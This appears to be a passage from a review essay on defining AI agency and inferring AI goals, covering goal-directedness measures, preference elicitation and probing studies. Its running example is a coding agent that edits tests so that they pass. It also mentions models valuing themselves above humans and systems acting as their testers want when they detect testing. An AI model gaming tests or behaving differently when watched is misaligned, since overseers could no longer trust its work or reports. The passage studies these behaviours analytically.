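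Foster (2026) distinguishes capability from authority in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. An agent that can delete a database may have authority to do so for one goal but not for another. Present computer systems check which user a program is running for, but they cannot represent authority that depends on a goal. For example, a coding agent may need permission to delete old test data, and that permission may also let it delete customer records.

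Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls an agent autonomous only if nobody holds a mandate over it. A mandate is a revocable authorisation that specifies what the agent may do on the holder's behalf. By this definition, a game-playing program that trains against itself is autonomous, but a coding agent that works for a developer is "delegated", even if she doesn't look at its work for a week. A company that advertises an "autonomous coding agent" could therefore be right by Feng and colleagues' definition and wrong by Ferreira's.

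### Is "agent" too loose a word?

Bent complains that researchers use "agent" for things that have little in common. For example, two papers at the same AI conference had the word in their titles, but one was about a group of language models that make medical decisions and the other was about systems that learn to play hide-and-seek through reinforcement learning. Bent worries that this confusion could lead governments to write outdated definitions into policy.

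*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which collects the attributes of agentic AI from 21 scholarly works, suggests that the problem is partly that authors use different labels. It finds that only Bent includes the dimension "temporal coherence", but that other authors discuss much the same thing under the heading of memory.

Bent proposes three minimum requirements. An agent must be able to make lasting, measurable changes to its environment, pursue goals through multi-step plans, and keep track of the state of its environment across interactions. Systems that qualify then get a profile on five dimensions. Bent calls the property being measured "agenticness" to avoid redefining the philosophical concept of agency.

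Foster's definition has four parts: a goal, a memory, a set of possible actions and observations, and a *policy generator*. While the system is running, the policy generator works out what to do without a complete, prebuilt model of the task. The definition excludes a language model without memory, a robot that follows a preset path, and a program that corrects computer network faults by fixed rules.

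Ferreira requires an agent to have five elements, each at least in part: perception, intent, constraint, feedback and a way of weighing what matters in the present situation. By this standard, a system's parts must work together to direct what it does, so having a model, memory and tools doesn't automatically make it an agent.

These proposals are more precise than everyday usage, but they haven't brought the fields closer to agreement. The next table compares three of this section's views. An asterisk marks a verdict that applies an author's criteria to a case the author doesn't settle.

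| System | Butlin | Dung | Foster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-playing program trained by reinforcement | Agent | Agent with low efficacy | Probably not an agent* |
| Language model that only predicts text | Not an agent | Minimal agent | Not an agent |
| The same model with tools, memory and a task | Not an agent* | More of an agent* | Agent |
| The same system after reinforcement learning on whole tasks | Agent* | More of an agent still* | Agent |

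The game-playing program is a standard example of an agent in reinforcement learning, but it probably doesn't meet Foster's definition because engineers fix its policy before anyone uses the program. A text predictor with tools meets Foster's definition but not Butlin's. Foster wants to know which systems need new methods for budgeting, supervision and debugging, while Butlin wants to know which systems have goals, so they need different definitions. Bent is right to criticise authors who use the word without defining it, but a single official definition would make at least one of these questions harder to ask.

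Strict minimum requirements can also make small differences look large. Bent and Foster both require memory that lasts from one interaction to the next. A coding agent that keeps notes between sessions meets this requirement. If its user turns the notes off, it may no longer qualify as an agent, even though it can still open the same files, run the same tests and fix the same bug within a single session. In a profile, only its memory score would fall.

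## Which goals can be attributed to an AI system?

A coding agent's profile can include a rating of moderately goal-directed without identifying the agent's goals. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to fix her login page, and it produces a working page and passing tests. It may have been aiming at either of these, at her approval, or at finishing quickly. Computer scientists call the problem of working out goals from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*, because the observer starts with a policy and looks for rewards that would explain it.

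Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. One that gives every outcome the same number fits any behaviour, though Jørgensen and colleagues point out that it makes no real predictions. Doubling every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, but this ambiguity is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. Experiments can resolve other ambiguities. If a robot always drives to the corner with the charger, its goal might be the charger or the corner, and moving the charger will show which. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that observing an agent's best policy in enough different environments removes ambiguities of this kind. Their result assumes that the agent always chooses the best policy, which neither people nor AI systems do.

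### Telling goals from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide what an observer has to infer into a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns rewards into choices, including its biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function fits any policy if the observer is free to choose the planner.

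Suppose a coding agent repairs the code when a bug is easy, but edits the test so that it passes when the bug is hard. At least five accounts fit this behaviour perfectly:

| Account | What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Repaired code | Well, except that it gives up when the work is hard |
| Indifferent | Nothing | It repairs easy bugs and edits tests for hard ones, whatever the rewards |
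| Flawless | To repair easy bugs and edit tests for hard ones | It always takes the action it wants most |
| Perverse | To avoid doing exactly what it does | It always takes the action it wants least |
| Reversed | Broken code | It mistakes bad for good, then chooses as in the sensible account |

Choosing the simplest account is unlikely to identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. Every account must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The indifferent, flawless and perverse accounts contain little else, so they are about as short as an account can be. The sensible account must also specify which actions are mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer. The reversed account is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so simplicity hardly distinguishes an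 agent that wants repaired code from one that wants broken code. These comparisons depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest, but they would already need to know which account is right.

More observation doesn't help, because the theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. The ambiguity also matters to someone who wants to serve the agent's goals. Whichever goal she chose from those that fit the behaviour, she might fall short of the best result by at least half as much as the worst possible helper would. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that behaviour alone can't supply them.

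The result matters less to someone who only wants to predict the agent. A real observer has seen a limited number of bugs, and she can't use the flawless account to predict anything about the next kind of bug, because it only lists what the agent has already done. The sensible and reversed accounts do give new predictions, but they give the same ones, so a forecaster doesn't need to choose between them.

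*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives language models fifteen choice tests, many of them established in economics, and estimates the models' preferences and errors together. It explicitly assumes that a model is more likely to choose options with higher utility but occasionally picks at random. Under that assumption, researchers can use the data to distinguish a weak preference from a random choice.

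### Better than guessing

A similar assumption underlies the best-developed measure of goal-directedness. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, follow Dennett in treating a system as goal-directed to the extent that a goal predicts what it does. To turn a goal into predictions, they use a *softly optimal* policy, which favours better options without always choosing the best. If $U$ is the utility function, the policy chooses option $d$ in situation $s$ with probability

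$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,E[U\mid d,s]\big)}{\sum_{d'}\exp\big(\beta\,E[U\mid d',s]\big)}$$

When $\beta$ is zero, the policy chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. Of all the policies that achieve a given average utility, the softly optimal one is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible about the system beyond how well it does. For a single choice among $n$ options, the system's *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) is

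$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;E_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

The first term measures how well the goal predicts the system's choices, and the second measures how well uniform guessing predicts them. For a series of decisions, we add up the differences.

Suppose the coding agent can either repair the code or edit the test, and it repairs the code 80 per cent of the time. The goal to be tested is a working login page, which is worth 1 if the page works and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction comes from setting $\beta$ to $\log 2$, which gives repairing the code a probability of $2/(2+\tfrac12)=0.8$. The score is then

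$$0.8\log 0.8+0.2\log 0.2-\log 0.5\approx -0.50+0.69=0.19$$

An agent that always repaired the code would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that tossed a coin would score 0. A score of 0.19 is weak evidence from one choice, but over 100 such choices, the record is about 230 million times as probable under the goal as under guessing.

An agent that repaired the code only 20 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, because a negative $\beta$ predicts its choices equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could put a minus sign on the scores of systems that do worse than chance. This convention would decide between the sensible and reversed accounts by assuming that a system wants what it brings about more often than chance would.

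The measure tends to give narrow goals higher scores. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on programs that had to cross a windy grid to reach a goal without going over a cliff. When they widened the goal from one square to as many as four, the best policy's score for that goal fell, because a wider goal is easier to reach by luck. But the policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so it scored higher for the goal of reaching only those squares, even though nobody had given it that goal.

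The measure also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Any system that always responds in the same way gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, which is the triviality objection again. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. The measure can't always be used to distinguish means from ends either. They prove that if a system's choices can affect one outcome only through another, the system scores at least as high for the second as for the first. For example, if the programmer approves any work that passes the tests, the agent will score at least as high for passing them as for pleasing her, even if pleasing her is its only goal.

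Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They point out that in a maze without cheese, a mouse looking for cheese may behave the same way as one wandering about. This is a fair point, but MacDermott and colleagues already treat a low score as a lack of evidence, and an experimenter can add cheese to distinguish the two. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that a goal can be described at many levels of detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, now or later, and to eat it or merely to have it. An observer could test each of these distinctions, but there would always be more to test. She therefore has to stop at the level of detail her purpose requires, and can say only that the mouse wants cheese rather than the alternatives she has tested.

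### Unable or unwilling?

An agent that builds a poor login page may be doing its best with little skill, or it may be skilled and not trying very hard. MEG gives both a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from what they call willingness by comparing a model's result with the result it could have achieved by using all its relevant abilities:

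$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

The three quantities are the model's average result, the average result of random choices, and the estimated average if the model used its abilities fully. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If randomly chosen pairs average 15 centimetres, the model's towers average 16.5, and its estimated average at full ability is 17, its score is 0.75. Even a model that is bad at building towers can score 1 if it uses its abilities fully.

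To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of each task separately. In the tower task, a model isn't told the heights of the blocks, but it can measure them any number of times with an imprecise instrument. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

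There were four main tasks, each with three to five blocks:

- In *information gathering*, the model measured the blocks and built the tallest tower it could from two of them.
- In *cognitive effort*, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- In *plan and execute*, it also had to build those towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it.
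- The *combined* task was the same, except that the model had to measure the blocks first.

Everitt and colleagues tested three Gemini models, three GPT models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku in the spring of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short of full goal-directedness in the information-gathering and combined tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once and built its towers without measuring again, although its output included a remark that it probably should. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building specified towers but no better than other models when it also had to plan them, which lowered its score.

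The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. A separate test, in which a tower kept falling and the model could give up or rebuild it, produced a similar order except among the Gemini models. This suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement didn't bring it close to its full ability.

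These models are now old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful, but it measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that measured each block only once might have been pursuing both goals quite efficiently, and its low score would reflect a conflict between them, not a lack of effort. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises here too, because the same behaviour can look like a mistake on one account of a system's goals and a sensible choice on another.

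### Do language models have preferences?

Researchers can look for goals that nobody put in the prompt by asking models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew up 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented pairs of these outcomes to 23 language models and required each model to choose one outcome from each pair. They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, because models may favour whichever option comes first.

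They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. They gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers. To compare $x$ with $y$, they divided the difference between the averages by the combined spread:

$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below $z$. For example, if the parrot's average utility is 1 higher than the goldfish's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time.

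A utility function cannot represent cyclic preferences like those of the vineyard partners. A model that chose at random between each pair of outcomes would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, whereas the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems that become more coherent as the models grow, and report that some models valued themselves above human beings.

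The coherence has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used to fit them, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and subject.

Coherent choices are weak evidence that a system wants anything. A program that always picked the longer of two sentences would produce almost no preference cycles, and its choices would be easy to predict, yet hardly anyone would say that it cared about what the sentences described. To show that a model's preference ranking is a set of goals, researchers must show that it affects what the model does when nobody is asking about preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its rankings in behavioural experiments, and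 its subtitle reports a "utility-behavior gap". *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews similar evidence from earlier studies. One found that the consistency of a model's values depends strongly on how researchers ask about them, and others found large differences between the values that models state and the choices they make.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required twenty models from ten providers to carry out the tasks they chose. All twenty had similar preferences over questions and over tasks from people's jobs. Choices that a model has to act on are better evidence of how an agent would behave if its user let it choose its own work. But nobody knows whether a model loses anything by choosing a dull task, as a person would lose an afternoon. The models' preferences could be similar because companies train them on similar texts with similar methods.

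### Looking inside

Evidence from inside a model can help distinguish a strange goal from a mistaken belief. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change the model's performance, which suggests that it was responding to the goal's position rather than to a familiar pattern.

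When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from texts about games that keys lead to progress, and that this association competed with its instructions. Someone who saw only the moves towards the key might instead conclude that the model had the goal of getting keys.

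They then trained small networks, called *probes*, to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The better kind of probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and its goal close to their true positions, but it was poor at finding walls. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map. In those cases, the model may have been pursuing the right goal with a mistaken map.

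This is a promising way to tell goals from errors, but the figure needs caution because some wrong moves would fit the probe's map by luck. The map also predicted the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid did, so some of its errors were probably the probe's rather than the model's. Another probe, designed to detect plans, predicted the next move 66 per cent of the time just before the model acted, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the model had reasoned at all, a probe predicted five moves in a row 7 per cent of the time, against 0.1 per cent for guessing.

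Finding information in a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to change its own position or the goal's position on the map it appears to have. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer of the network at once, and they regard the causal link as an open question. A model could also record where a goal is without wanting to reach it, just as a guard can know where a safe is without wanting to rob it. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that researchers need behavioural as well as internal evidence to identify beliefs, desires and intentions.

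### What does a language model want?

Philosophers disagree about whether evidence of this kind could ever show that a language model wants something. *Interpretationism*, the kind of view that Dennett held, implies that it could, if the want explained the model's behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress that, on this view, very simple creatures can have desires without being conscious or intelligent. They think the view could explain how language models refer to new things. A coding agent can invent a name for a function and then use it correctly, although no human author ever used that name. If the agent can have intentions, it can refer to the function in much the way a programmer does. In 2025, Lederman and Simon Goldstein applied interpretationism to the question of what ChatGPT wants.

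Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for inner representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions for representation in several philosophical theories. Dispositions are a separate matter because they concern what a system would do across many circumstances. If a coding agent protects the customer database when the programmer asks politely but deletes it when she is curt, it is hard to say that the agent wants the database to be safe, however well it represents the database.

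Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. If they are right, a model that answers "A" in a survey or writes "I want to help" hasn't stated a preference. But their argument largely doesn't affect evidence from actions, because a command can delete a database whether or not it means anything.

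Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks whether a model's replies have motives like ours. People ask questions because they want to know something and think the listener may be able to tell them. Suppose the coding agent asks the programmer which database she uses. Saying that it wants to know explains its behavior well if it asks only when it can't find out for itself, and then uses her answer. If it would ask even after reading the answer in a file, and would write the same code whatever she replied, the question was a habit of speech.

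According to the role-play objection, a goal attributed to a model may belong only to the character it plays, as the wish to kill Duncan belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor. But an actor also has goals of her own, such as not hurting anyone, that persist during the play and after it. A researcher could likewise give a model many different roles and see which preferences persist. If a coding agent refuses to leak passwords as a pirate, a butler and a rival company's assistant, that refusal is a better guide to how it will behave in its next job than any one character's opinions.

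A defender of the objection can say that underneath its other parts, the model is still playing the assistant its developer trained it to be. But if it never leaves that part, attributing the goal to the character doesn't change what anyone should expect. If something can lead the model to drop the part, for example a long conversation or a clever prompt, the objection is useful because a goal observed in ordinary use may not last in unusual conditions.

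### Whose goal is it?

When the coding agent fixes the login page, it may serve several goals at once. Its developer wants customers to renew their subscriptions, the programmer wants people to be able to log in, and the model may have learned in training to try to pass tests. A group can also have a goal that none of its members has. For example, the two parts of a recommender can together pursue a reward that neither part aims at, and agents that had been told to work alone cooperated to attack Hugging Face.

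A model's estimate of a user's goal can also differ from the user's actual goal. Developers increasingly build agents that use a language model to estimate how much a person would pay for different things, and then act on a utility function fitted to those estimates. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk et al., 2026) tested whether such estimates are consistent with one another. If a model estimates that a woman would pay £30 for one lamp and £20 for another, it should also estimate that £10 would compensate her for swapping the first lamp for the second. The paper found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the model's estimates. An agent whose only goal was to serve her could therefore still buy the wrong lamp.

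When the same action serves all these goals, behaviour can't show which of them the agent has. Suppose that in ordinary jobs, repairing the code is the only way to get both a working page and passing tests, and the agent does so 95 per cent of the time. Its MEG score is 0.49 for each goal. Then suppose a researcher writes some faulty tests that only a broken page can pass. If the agent makes the page work in 80 per cent of these jobs, it scores 0.19 for a working page and −0.19 for passing tests, where the minus sign means it did worse than chance. Likewise, nobody could tell whether the ice-cream kiosks were one agent or two until the sale brought their profits into conflict.

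Cooperation hides differences in goals because each partner can get what it wants by helping the other. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice that can smell cheese and choose at the same moment where to go. In the cooperative version, both benefit whichever of them finds it. A mouse that wants to eat the cheese and a mouse that only wants it found will both head straight for it. If only the first to arrive can eat, the mouse that wants to eat will race, while the other has no reason to.

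Competition can also mislead, because it gives each side a reason to disguise its goal. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, its rival has to work out whether the first mouse has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing. The answer depends on what each mouse thinks the other will do, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Similarly, an AI system that could tell it was being tested might choose whatever its testers wanted to see. A conflict between goals is therefore most informative when the system has no reason to think anyone is watching.

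The following tests would separate goals that normally go together in the five cases:

| System | Two goals that usually agree | A test that separates them | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A room at 20 degrees, or a sensor at 20 degrees | Put a warm lamp beside the sensor | The heating stays off and the room gets cold, so the sensor goal fits better |
| Bacterium | Food, or active receptors | Add a useless chemical that resembles food | It swims towards the chemical, so the receptor goal fits better |
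| Honeybee colony | More of the queen's offspring, or more of each worker's own | See what happens to eggs that workers lay | Other workers eat most of them, so the queen's offspring fit better |
| Coding agent | A working page, or passing tests | Write tests that only a broken page can pass | It depends on the model and its instructions |
| Person with coding agent | The page she wants, or the page she asked for | Leave something she cares about out of the instruction | The software delivers what she asked for and she sends it back, so they have different goals |

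Before drawing conclusions from the test for the coding agent, the researcher should confirm that the agent can repair the page when nothing stands in its way. Otherwise, a broken page may show only a lack of skill. She should also confirm that the agent can tell that the tests are faulty. An agent that trusts them may break the page while believing it is fixing it, and a programmer who wanted a working page might make the same mistake.
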